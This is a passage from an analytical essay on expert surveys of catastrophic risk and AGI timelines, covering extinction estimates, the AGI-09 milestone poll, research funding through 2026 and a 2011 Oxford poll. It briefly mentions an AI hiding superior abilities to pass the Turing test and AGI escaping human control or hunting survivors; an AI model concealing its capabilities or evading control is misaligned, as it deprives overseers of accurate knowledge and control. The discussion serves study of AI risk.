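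Participants also gave a 30% chance that wars would kill a billion people, which is harder to assess. Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946, and such conflicts can escalate quickly because governments have far more resources than rebels do. But a billion deaths is about 500 times the total in the table. A war on that scale would have to be different in kind from recent ones, probably nuclear or fought with weapons that do not yet exist, so counts of current conflicts are little help in estimating its probability.

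### Disasters that have not happened

Since July 2008 no nuclear war, act of nuclear terrorism, nanotech weapon, nanotech accident or superintelligent AI has killed a million people. No engineered pandemic has either, unless COVID-19 was one. The absence of these disasters would be unsurprising even if every estimate were correct, so it does not show that the participants were too pessimistic.

Take nuclear war, to which participants gave a 30% chance of killing at least a million people. That leaves a 70% chance of no such war in the 91.5 years from July 2008 to the end of 2099. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of getting through the first 18.2 years without one is 0.7 raised to the power 18.2/91.5, and the chance of a war in that time is

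1 − 0.7^(18.2/91.5) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. The same calculation for the other risks gives these figures.

| Disaster killing at least 1 million | Median chance before 2100 | Implied chance by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 30% | 7% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 7% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 6% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 3% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotech accident | 5% | 1% |

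If the six risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them until October 2026 is about 77%.

Eighteen years without such a nuclear war are only weak evidence against the participants' 30% estimate. Suppose a sceptic in 2008 had put the chance at 3%. The chance of no such war by late 2026 was 99.4% on the sceptic's view and 93.1% on the participants' view. Someone who in 2008 thought the two views equally likely to be right should now give the participants' view a little over 48% and the sceptic's a little under 52%. A participant who still believes in the same yearly risk should lower the 30% only to about 25%, because fewer years remain.

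The absence is even weaker evidence about risks that participants expected to grow. Nobody has yet built the molecular manufacturing that nanotech weapons would require, so these weapons could hardly have killed anyone by 2026, however dangerous they might be in 2080. This counts against anyone who expected the technology early, but the questionnaire had no question about when it would arrive.

Extinction estimates are even harder to test, because anyone alive to check one will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was large or small. Readers can assess the 19% only by examining the reasons for it and comparing it with other people's estimates.

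### Later estimates of extinction

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had taken part in a lecture at the 2008 conference, gave his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He reviewed the science on each risk, then estimated the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His total was one in six, and AI accounted for more than half of it, at one in ten. He warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low. He also assumed that humanity would make some effort to reduce the risks, and thought the total would be nearer one in three without it.

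Ord's total is close to the 19% from 2008, but besides extinction it includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent tyranny. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on a later forecasting exercise, treats Ord's figure as a 16% chance of extinction. His estimate for extinction alone must be lower, though he did not give one.

That exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported on in 2023. Its 169 participants were split roughly evenly between experts on the risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The procedure was much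 more careful than the Oxford questionnaire. However, the organisers could not pay anyone for being right about 2100, so for distant questions they rewarded participants partly for predicting what others would say.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In 2022 that was about 800 million people, close to the 2008 threshold of a billion. The next table compares the extinction estimates with the earlier ones.

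| | Oxford participants, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Tournament experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction before 2100 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
| Any cause | 19% | 17% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |

The tournament covered about 14 fewer years than the Oxford poll, but this explains little of the difference. At a constant yearly risk, a participant who gave 19% in 2008 should have given about 16% in late 2022, still more than twice the experts' figure. The difference is more likely due to who answered, since people who attend or lecture at a conference on global catastrophe are probably more worried about extinction than most specialists in a single risk. The tournament also gave its participants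 months to reconsider, though it is hard to say how much that lowered their numbers.

AI ranks above engineered pandemics and nuclear war in all four columns. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that this may be because an AI, unlike a virus, could deliberately hunt down survivors. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in Oxford in 2008. The agreement among the four groups is some evidence for the ranking, but they had read many of the same arguments, so their judgements were not independent.

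### Experts and superforecasters on AI

The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The superforecasters also gave lower estimates than the experts for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but AI accounted for more of the difference in total extinction risk than either of these.

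The months of discussion had not resolved the disagreement, so in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. After two months of reading and argument, the groups remained far apart. If one side had just missed some fact or argument, its members would probably have changed their views more.

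Experts know the technology, but many of them may have entered the field because it already alarmed them. Superforecasters have shown that they can judge probabilities well, but on questions that are settled within months or a few years, often with plenty of precedents. They usually start from how often similar things have happened, which helps little with extinction by AI because it has no precedent.

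The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, all settled by mid-2025. The groups did about equally well overall, which weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters because of their record. Both underestimated progress in AI, so anyone whose low extinction estimate rested on powerful AI being far off has reason to raise it. This does not show that the groups' extinction estimates were too low, since a person can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control.

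AI researchers have since given estimates similar to those of the Oxford participants. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. The Oxford median was also 5%, but that figure was for extinction alone, by 2100. Because the 2023 question was broader and did not have that deadline, respondents as worried as the Oxford participants should have given a higher number.

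## The AGI-09 assessment: when 21 researchers expected four milestones

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom asked the Oxford participants how likely superintelligent AI was to kill large numbers of people before 2100, but not when such AI might exist. Eight months later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked people who were trying to build human-level AI about timing.

These people had come to AGI-09, held in Arlington, Virginia, from 6 to 9 March 2009. According to *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter, 2009), most AI researchers had for decades built systems for one specific task. The conference was for those who wanted to return to the field's original aim of broad, human-like intelligence. The organisers received 67 submissions and accepted 33 as full papers and 13 as position papers. About 100 people attended, according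 to *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009). Most came from universities, and others from Google, General Electric, AT&T and AI start-ups.

Ben Goertzel, one of the three authors, chaired the conference and so had a stake in the field whose prospects they were assessing. His father, Ted Goertzel, is a sociologist. Baum had held a fellowship in 2008 for research on the human side of environmental change, which may explain why they modeled their assessment on a study of climate scientists.

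### The respondents and the questionnaire

Eleven of the 21 respondents worked or studied at universities: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Six others led research, three at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at major corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit organisation and one was a software patent attorney. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research. Goertzel and colleagues call the group "leading specialists". That description is generous because more than a quarter were still students, though all of them had thought about AGI before.

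About a fifth of the people at the conference responded, on paper and not anonymously. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the response rate as unknown, so readers can't tell whether the other attendees declined or never received a form. AI Impacts expects AGI researchers to lean towards early dates in any case, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and people tend to be optimistic about their own projects.

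The authors knew who had written each form, so they could email respondents individual questions about their answers. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) report in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that 18 of the 21 replied. The AGI-09 assessment therefore collected reasons as well as numbers, which was its main advantage over the Oxford polls. The drawback is that respondents with doubts about AGI had to express them under their own names to the chairman of an AGI conference.

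The form called for twenty dates from each respondent: a best guess and 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% dates for each of four milestones. The questions that followed covered funding, technical methods and possible harm.

The milestones were these:

- **Turing test:** a machine carries on a conversation well enough to pass as human.
- **Third grade:** a machine solves problems as well as a pupil in the third year of American elementary school, who is eight or nine years old.
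- **Nobel science:** a machine does scientific work good enough to win a Nobel Prize.
- **Superhuman:** a machine goes beyond the human level of intelligence.

None of these milestones fully defines human-level AI. A machine could pass a third-grade exam but be useless at most jobs, and one that did brilliant chemistry might be unable to look after a child. The superhuman milestone is the vaguest, since respondents had to decide which abilities counted and how far the machine had to surpass people.

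### The dates

Sandberg and Bostrom give the median dates for three of the milestones. They assume no large increase in funding.

| Milestone | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives a median of 2045 for superhuman intelligence, the same as the 50% date for Nobel-level science.

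All three 10% medians fall in 2020, eleven years after the conference, so at least half of the respondents gave each of these milestones a 10% chance or better by then. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the identical dates don't show that respondents thought an early Nobel Prize as likely as an early third-grade exam. The later dates are more spread out. For Nobel science, the 50% median comes 25 years after the 10% median, and the 90% median comes 55 years after that. One would expect this pattern for an uncertain project, because it can't succeed before today but can run late by any amount.

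A chart in the magazine article by Goertzel and colleagues shows the respondents' individual best guesses. Fifteen of the 21 expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, and seven expected Nobel-quality science by the 2020s. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, on the technology site Slashdot, the user destinyland counted five who also expected superhuman intelligence within 20 years. The chart shows eleven expecting superhuman intelligence by the 2040s and nine expecting that machines will never reach it.

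Eleven of the 21 respondents expected superhuman machines by the 2040s. If "never" counts as the latest possible answer, the median is the eleventh answer in order, which is the latest date given by those eleven people. Had the person who gave it answered "never" instead, the median would have moved past 2050. A reader who sees only the median of 2045 would not guess that almost half the group ruled the milestone out.

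The Turing test median is more reliable but still imprecise. If the 21 had been a random sample of everyone working on AGI, the median of the whole field would lie between the sixth and sixteenth earliest answers with a probability of about 97%. It would fall outside that range only if at least sixteen of the 21 came from the same half of the field. Nine respondents expected a pass within ten to twenty years, so the sixth answer was no later than about 2030. Only fifteen expected one by the 2040s, so the sixteenth was 2050 or later. The published median of 2040 is therefore compatible with a median for the field anywhere from about 2030 to 2050, and perhaps outside those years. The respondents were volunteers, which adds an error that this calculation leaves out.

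### Disagreement over the order

The order in which respondents expected the milestones surprised Goertzel and colleagues. Respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would arrive last or together with another milestone, but they disagreed widely about the other three. Children learn to hold a conversation long before any of them does research. In a passage quoted by AI Impacts, Baum and colleagues remark that if AI developed the same way, Nobel-level science should take much longer than passing the Turing test. Several respondents expected the Nobel-level science first.

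They argued that a machine has to seem human to pass the Turing test, and humans get bored, lose the thread, make mistakes and think about sex. A machine without these weaknesses would have to fake them and conceal any ability that no person has. One respondent wrote that such a machine must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought that the test required the same kinds of intelligence as Nobel-level science, plus the imitation of human quirks. A machine built for science wouldn't need the quirks and would probably work better without them. There is also little reason to pay for a machine that pretends to be less capable than it is.

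This argument has some merit, but it compares the two tasks only for a machine that already has a first-rate mind. For such a machine, science may well be easier than the Turing test. A much weaker machine might still hold a pleasant conversation about films and the weather, and it would have no superior abilities to hide. Whether it could pass depends on how hard the judges question it. The argument gives a reason to doubt that the Turing test must be passed first, but it does not show that Nobel-level science will come before it.

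Third-grade schoolwork raises a similar difficulty. One respondent suggested that advances in language processing might get a machine through the exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". Respondents may therefore have given earlier or later dates depending on whether they had in mind a machine that could pass an exam or one as intelligent as a child.

The medians hide the researchers' disagreement. The median date for passing the Turing test is five years before the one for Nobel-quality science, but this doesn't mean most of them expected that order, as an example with three invented respondents shows.

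| Respondent | Turing test | Nobel science |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2050 | 2045 |
| Second | 2040 | 2030 |
| Third | 2035 | 2060 |
| *Median* | *2040* | *2045* |

Two of the three expect Nobel science first, yet their medians are exactly those of AGI-09.

### What "best guess" meant

The form had no separate space for a 50% date, so the 50% dates in the table of results are the respondents' best guesses. This assumes that each person meant the year by which success was as likely as not. Some may instead have meant the single most likely year, which is usually earlier than the 50% date when a long delay is possible.

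A respondent might give a milestone a 25% chance of being reached by 2025, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060. She may also think 2030 is the most likely single year, because the rest of her expectations are spread thinly over the following century. If asked for a best guess, she could reasonably write either 2030 or 2040.

The other dates on the form offer a partial check on whether a respondent's "best guess" was a 50% date. A 50% date has to lie between the same person's 25% and 75% dates, so a best guess outside that range must mean something else. AI Impacts examined the individual answers and found that only Participant 17 seems to have used "best guess" in another sense. One such answer among 21 would barely change the median. However, the woman in the example would pass the check with either answer, so other respondents may have given their most likely year. If so, the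 published 50% dates are somewhat too early.

### Five minutes or an hour

When Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, he described judges questioning the machine for five minutes. Some AGI-09 respondents asked which version the form meant. According to AI Impacts, the survey's authors verbally told them to assume a one-hour test, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one with tricks. There is no record of what the respondents who did not ask had in mind. Any who assumed five minutes probably gave earlier dates than they would have for an hour, which would make the medians earlier.

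The choice of judges for a Turing test matters as much as its length. The respondent who made the argument about boredom and sexual attraction later identified himself in a blog post about the article by Goertzel and colleagues. He had always assumed that the judges would understand psychiatry, the brain and AI, and would quickly expose anything less than human. He was puzzled that 42% of respondents expected AI to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years, while only 38% expected third-grade ability in that time. He suspected the influence of ELIZA, a 1960s program that led some people to think they were reading a human doctor's words. But with 21 respondents, the difference is nine people against eight, which needs no explanation. His strict reading of the test is more informative, because it shows that at least one respondent had in mind something far harder than small talk with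 a stranger.

Later researchers disagree about what Baum and colleagues meant by the Turing test. Müller and Bostrom write that they took it to capture all and only the intelligent behaviour of humans. AI Impacts thinks they had ordinary social conversation in mind, and the evidence favours this view. Baum and colleagues' worry about chatbots and their comparison with a child's development make sense for a test of conversation, but much less for a test of everything people can do. The respondents' answers also support it. If the test covered all human intelligence, it would include Nobel science, so no respondent could consistently give Nobel science the later date, and the Nobel median could not be later than the Turing median. It is five years later, so at least some respondents must have understood the test more narrowly.

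### Whether the results justified the conclusion

Baum and colleagues conclude that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term. They note that most respondents expected it within the coming decades, and that every respondent saw some chance of a machine reaching some of the milestones in that time. The second finding is weaker than it looks, because "some of the milestones" may mean only the third-grade exam. In their magazine article they went further, writing that "human-level AGI just around the corner" was no longer a fringe belief, and citing AI@50, Klein's survey and their own poll as pointing to mid-century.

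A month after the article appeared, a blogger objected in *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010) that 82% of respondents at AI@50 had answered "more than 50 years" or "never", and called the article's claim about mid-century "simply without merit". People who thought AGI impossible were unlikely to attend an AGI conference, and even there nine of 21 doubted that machines would ever become superhuman. In their own research, the blogger had found few scientists who expected such machines soon. A roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University thought it silly to promise a human mind within twenty years when nobody yet understood a lobster's nervous system. A reader replied that engineers might match human intelligence without first understanding the brain.

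The full AI@50 results, which Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, mostly support the blogger. Respondents were asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Those who took "earliest" literally gave their most optimistic date, yet only 23 of the 123 answers fell within 50 years.

Another question at the same conference asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and 44 of 89 answers fell within 50 years. Understanding the brain well enough to build a simulation is different from building one, and fewer people answered this question. But the gap between half the answers here and a fifth on the other question suggests that many participants had more doubts about simulating "every aspect" of intelligence than about a thinking machine.

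The more modest claim, about fringe beliefs, still holds despite the objection. AI@50 brought together many prominent AI researchers, including all the surviving participants of the Dartmouth workshop. If almost a fifth of the answers at such a meeting put a complete simulation of human intelligence within 50 years, the belief was a minority view but not a fringe one. This is better evidence than anything from AGI-09, where nearly everyone came because they already took AGI seriously. A possibility also doesn't have to be likely to deserve attention. Cities prepare for floods they expect once in a century, and respondents at both conferences gave human-level AI better odds than that.

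## The AGI-09 questions about funding, methods and harm

The 21 participants first gave dates for the four milestones assuming no large increase in funding. Baum and colleagues then asked them for dates again, assuming AGI research received $100 billion a year. According to AI Impacts, the answers moved by only a few years. That is small compared with the participants' uncertainty, since their median 10% and 90% dates for the Turing test were 55 years apart.

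The result is harder to interpret because some forms mistakenly had $1 billion instead of $100 billion, and AI Impacts does not say how many. If participants expected the larger sum to shift the dates more, then the answers, which mix the two versions, understate the effect they expected from $100 billion.

The error matters less if they thought AGI research could not make good use of more than $1 billion a year anyway, as at least one of them did. In his blog post on the article by Goertzel and colleagues, he called $100 billion "a little rich", though he understood it as a way of asking how fast research could go if money were virtually no obstacle. He thought the right people could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million. Because a government would struggle to identify those people, he proposed spending $2–4 billion over the ten years, starting many teams with $10–30 million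 each and then shifting money towards those with the best results. He was almost certain that such a project could succeed. Its budget works out at $200–400 million a year, less than even the misprinted sum.

### Why participants doubted that money would help

Many participants thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable and dedicated people, who would not need much money. Some expected a large increase in funding to do harm. Goertzel and colleagues quote one who feared that scholars would turn to "making money and administration", and another who expected that, in the long run, rich funding would corrupt the field and silence dissenters. A third participant compared AGI to a craft in which people make each generation of tools with the previous one, and thought even a crash programme would have to wait for the tools to mature.

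Several participants wanted modest grants for groups with different approaches instead of one large project like the Manhattan Project. They pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the government launched in 1982 to build parallel computers that reasoned by formal logic. According to ZME Science, the project promised machines that could hold a casual conversation by the 1990s, but none appeared. The project cost several hundred million dollars over about a decade, less than a hundredth of what the AGI-09 condition would have provided in one year, so its failure is a better argument against relying on one approach than against spending a lot.

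Goertzel and colleagues consider the doubts very likely sincere, because AGI researchers would gain most from extra funding. But a programme of $100 billion a year would probably have favoured large institutions and established methods, and a researcher with an unusual theory and a small laboratory could expect to lose from it. People whose work needed huge computers also had little reason to attend a small conference on AGI, so the group may have included few of those best placed to judge what more money could achieve.

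Ben Goertzel himself seems to have expected more from a determined effort. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that in a talk that year he recalled an earlier one called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning a beneficial transformation of the world by machine intelligence. He said seven years were now left, though the ten-year estimate had assumed that people really tried.

### Spending up to late 2026

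Large technology companies now invest far more than $100 billion a year in data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending (purchases of long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The four spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026 and expected to spend $720–740 billion for the year. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) describes a similar total as spending on artificial intelligence, which is too broad because Amazon's share, about $220 billion, also pays for warehouses and delivery.

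Most importantly, companies use data centres for more than research. The same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Comparing the spending with the AGI-09 condition requires knowing how much of the computing goes to research, which few companies publish.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came close to doing so in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates the split from the company's accounts.

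| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| *Total* | *$2.33 billion* | *$8.95 billion* |

In early 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $12 billion a year on computing for research and internal use. This is an eighth of the sum in the AGI-09 question, or about a twelfth after adjusting for the rise of roughly half in American prices since 2009. The figure excludes researchers' salaries but includes running Claude for the company's own staff, which is only partly research. In six months Anthropic spent more on this computing than the blogging participant wanted for his entire ten-year project.

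It is uncertain whether the whole industry has reached $100 billion a year for research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, and Meta about $44 billion, but these budgets also cover products such as phones and virtual-reality headsets. Adding the cloud companies' investment to the AI developers' spending would count many of the same machines twice, because Anthropic rents its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

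Two other figures in the news, the money raised from investors and the value of contracts for future computing, are poor measures of research spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts the computing commitments Anthropic had made since the end of 2025 at $417 billion, under agreements that last up to 20 years. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If two thirds of that computing went to research and internal use, as in early 2026, Anthropic alone would spend almost $70 billion a year on those uses.

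Total AI investment has reached the $100 billion a year that the participants imagined, but about fifteen years late, and research funding alone may be close to that amount. The participants imagined the money going to a small field in 2009, whereas most of it came in the 2020s, after the field had produced something investors wanted.

### Computing power and cheap ideas

The main evidence that spending sped up progress comes from language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, falls smoothly as the computing power used in training grows. When they chose the model's size well for each budget, the loss was roughly proportional to the computing power raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computing therefore multiplied the loss by

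10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

which is a reduction of about 11%. The pattern held over a range in which the largest budget was millions of times the smallest, so a company could estimate in advance how much better its next model would predict.

Better prediction mattered because it brought new abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had much the same design as GPT-2, from the year before, but over a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. GPT-3 could often translate a sentence or answer a question after seeing a few examples, which GPT-2 did poorly. Since the design had hardly changed, most of the improvement must have come from the larger model and the extra data and computing.

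Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. The company told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, yet it used about two thirds of its computing for training, research and internal work. Its managers evidently believe that more computing leads to better models, and they gave up immediate sales for that. They could be wrong, but they have more at stake than someone answering a poll.

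On the other hand, several of the ideas behind these models cost little to develop. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Their success persuaded much of the field to take up such networks. In 2017 eight researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and trained the larger of their two main models in three and a half days on eight processors. Small groups with modest equipment made both advances, much as the AGI-09 participants would have expected.

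Ideas also continued to matter after the large budgets arrived. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier DeepMind model and used the same amount of computing, but performed better. The discovery saved money, but the researchers had used a great deal of computing to reach it, training more than 400 models.

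Many researchers still doubt that money alone is enough. Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Wasted?*, reports a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought it unrealistic to reach AGI with existing transformer-based technology. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* mentions a new alternative to ever larger training runs, in which a model spends more time working on a problem before it answers. This method also uses computing power, but after training, when the model is working on a problem.

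Most likely, money and ideas each made the other more valuable. In 2010 the field did not yet have the transformer and had only begun to use graphics cards for neural networks, so much of a hundred billion dollars might have gone to the wrong projects, as the participants feared. Ten years later researchers had a method that improved predictably with scale, and money could do far more. The participants may have been right about the effect of funding over the next few years but wrong about its effect in the period when most of their predicted dates fell.

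Spending records can't show whether the participants correctly estimated the effect of extra funding, because nobody can observe what would have happened with a different level of funding. Suppose one participant expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2040 without extra funding and in 2036 with it, and a machine passes in 2030 after years of heavy spending. Both dates were too late, but the four-year difference could still be right. Nobody can observe whether a machine would have passed in 2034 without the money, as that difference implies, or at some other time, such as 2060.

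The fact that spending and ability rose together also does not show which caused the other. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, largely because businesses used Claude to write software and do office work, and its spending on research and internal computing grew about fivefold. Research led to commercial success, but that success also paid for more research. Experiments that vary the amount of computing and keep the method the same, like those of 2020, provide better evidence. They show how computing affects the results of a given method, but not how soon someone with less money would have found a better method.

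### Combined designs and single methods

Baum and colleagues also asked which technical approach would contribute critically to the first human-level AGI. They offered seven single approaches: formal neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic (reasoning with statements that are only partly certain), evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory and nonlinear dynamical systems. A strong majority favoured the eighth option, an "integrative design" that combined several of these. No single approach had strong support from more than a few participants, though probability theory had the most.

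A few participants were confident that robotics was the right path to AGI in the fairly near future, while the rest thought AGI probably wouldn't need a body. The form also had questions on whether AGI would need quantum computers or hypercomputing, a hypothetical kind of computation that no ordinary computer can perform.

The preference for combinations departed from earlier practice. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection from the same research community, notes that most of the ambitious AGI projects had been symbolic, which means they used explicit statements and rules. By 2009 many researchers had seen such projects stall and concluded that no single technique would be enough.

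The setting also favoured this answer. Goertzel, who would see each participant's answers, described his own programme as integrative in the talk that The New Atlantis reported. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction on a Temple University website, lists an "integrative viewpoint" among the features that distinguish AGI research from other AI. There the phrase means that one system should learn, reason, perceive and communicate. Someone who held that view could easily come to believe that the system needs a different technique for each of these abilities, although this does not follow.

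Undecided participants had a further reason to choose the combined design, because it could include any of the others. Someone who thought neural networks, logic and evolution might all play a part could choose it without saying which mattered most. The majority is therefore less informative about what participants expected than a majority for a single method would have been.

Today's leading systems fit the answer in one sense, since they combine several methods. Their developers train a large neural network on text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for successful attempts. They also connect it to tools such as web search and programs that run code. Some earlier systems combined methods more thoroughly. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest and judge moves and a separate search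 procedure to look ahead.

These systems are mostly evidence against it in the sense that AGI researchers probably meant in 2009. Integrative designs of that time joined components based on different principles, perhaps a logic engine for reasoning, a probabilistic model for perception and an evolutionary method for inventing new procedures. In a current language model, one network handles language, reasoning, planning and most factual knowledge. Reinforcement learning adjusts that same network without adding a different kind of component. The search engine supplies information, but the network writes the queries and interprets the results.

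Supporters of probability theory could also claim some credit, since a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. But most of these supporters probably meant systems that represent causes and their probabilities explicitly, so that a person can inspect them. Formal neural networks attracted fewer supporters than probability theory but have so far contributed more than any other option on the list. The question was about the first human-level AGI, so it is still unsettled. If progress with large networks stopped short of that and developers had to add separate systems for memory or logical proof, the majority's answer would look better than it does in 2026.

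### The first developer and the chance of harm

The last topic was whether AGI would turn out badly for humanity. Baum and colleagues asked participants to suppose that a machine had passed the Turing test and to give the probability of a negative outcome for each of three possible developers: an open-source project, the United States military, and a private company seeking profit.

Estimates of the probability of a bad outcome ranged widely. Four participants put it above 60% whoever the developer was. Four, not necessarily the same ones, gave the same estimate for all three developers. The rest thought the developer made a difference but disagreed about which one was most dangerous.

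Participants' reasons help explain this. Several worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it. If the danger is that nobody can control an AGI, it matters little who builds it, except that some developers may be more careful than others. The risk of misuse differs more between an army, a company and a public project that anyone can copy. Participants could therefore agree about the technology and still give different numbers because they trusted different institutions.

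Participants may also have had different outcomes in mind. According to AI Impacts, the form asked about a "strongly negative-to-humanity outcome", which could mean extinction, a dictatorship or mass poverty. One participant predicted that within thirty years computers could do virtually all the work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers for pennies an hour, and that AGI would probably eliminate almost all of today's decently paid jobs. Goertzel and colleagues add that this would not necessarily be bad, and another participant looked forward to an early and pleasant retirement for everyone. Two people who expected the same events could therefore have given probabilities of 80% and 10% because they judged those events differently.

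For this reason one cannot compare the answers directly with the Oxford participants' 5% for human extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100. The AGI-09 question also took it for granted that someone had built the machine. To turn such an answer into a forecast, one has to multiply it by the chance that this happens. A participant who saw a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and a 60% chance of a bad outcome if one did would be giving

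0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

or a 30% chance that a machine passes by 2040 and things turn out badly, provided that the danger does not depend on the date. Even so, four out of 21 is a striking number at a conference for people who wanted to build AGI.

Ben Goertzel had a personal interest in two of the three cases. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) introduces him as chief executive of Novamente, an AI software company, and leader of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Because the forms were not anonymous, participants may have given lower numbers for companies and open-source projects than they believed.

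The three categories fit the developers of 2026 only loosely. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of its directors, although the founders will control just over half the votes on most other shareholder matters. A participant worried about the pursuit of profit might have given such a company a lower probability of harm than an ordinary one, or might have doubted that the structure would keep working when a lot of money was at stake.

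An AI's developer and its user can also be different. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March and won in a California court, while a judge in Washington sided with the government in a narrower case, and both sides are appealing. A participant in 2009 who feared that an army would misuse a private company's AI would have had to decide whether to count that risk under the company or the military.

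Unease about private control persists. TechSpot reports that 82% of respondents to the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence said AGI should be publicly owned if private organisations develop it, but that 70% opposed halting research until full safety mechanisms exist. These answers concern policy, so they do not show whether researchers now think a company is more likely than an army to cause a disaster.

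## The Winter Intelligence poll of January 2011

Almost two years after AGI-09, Sandberg and Bostrom polled a more mixed group about human-level AI at the Winter Intelligence Conference, which the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford from 14 to 17 January 2011. The first two days covered the unity of consciousness and less familiar kinds of intelligence, such as that of groups and animals. They ran the poll on 16 January, when the subject was the future of machine intelligence.

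The speakers that day included Moshe Looks of Google, on the prospects of simple statistical models, and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist at University College London, on combining brain research with machine learning to build AGI. Randal Koene spoke about moving human minds to other hardware, Bostrom about controlling superintelligent machines, and Yudkowsky about why making AI friendly is not simple. As in 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom don't say when participants filled in the form, so the talks may have influenced some of the answers.

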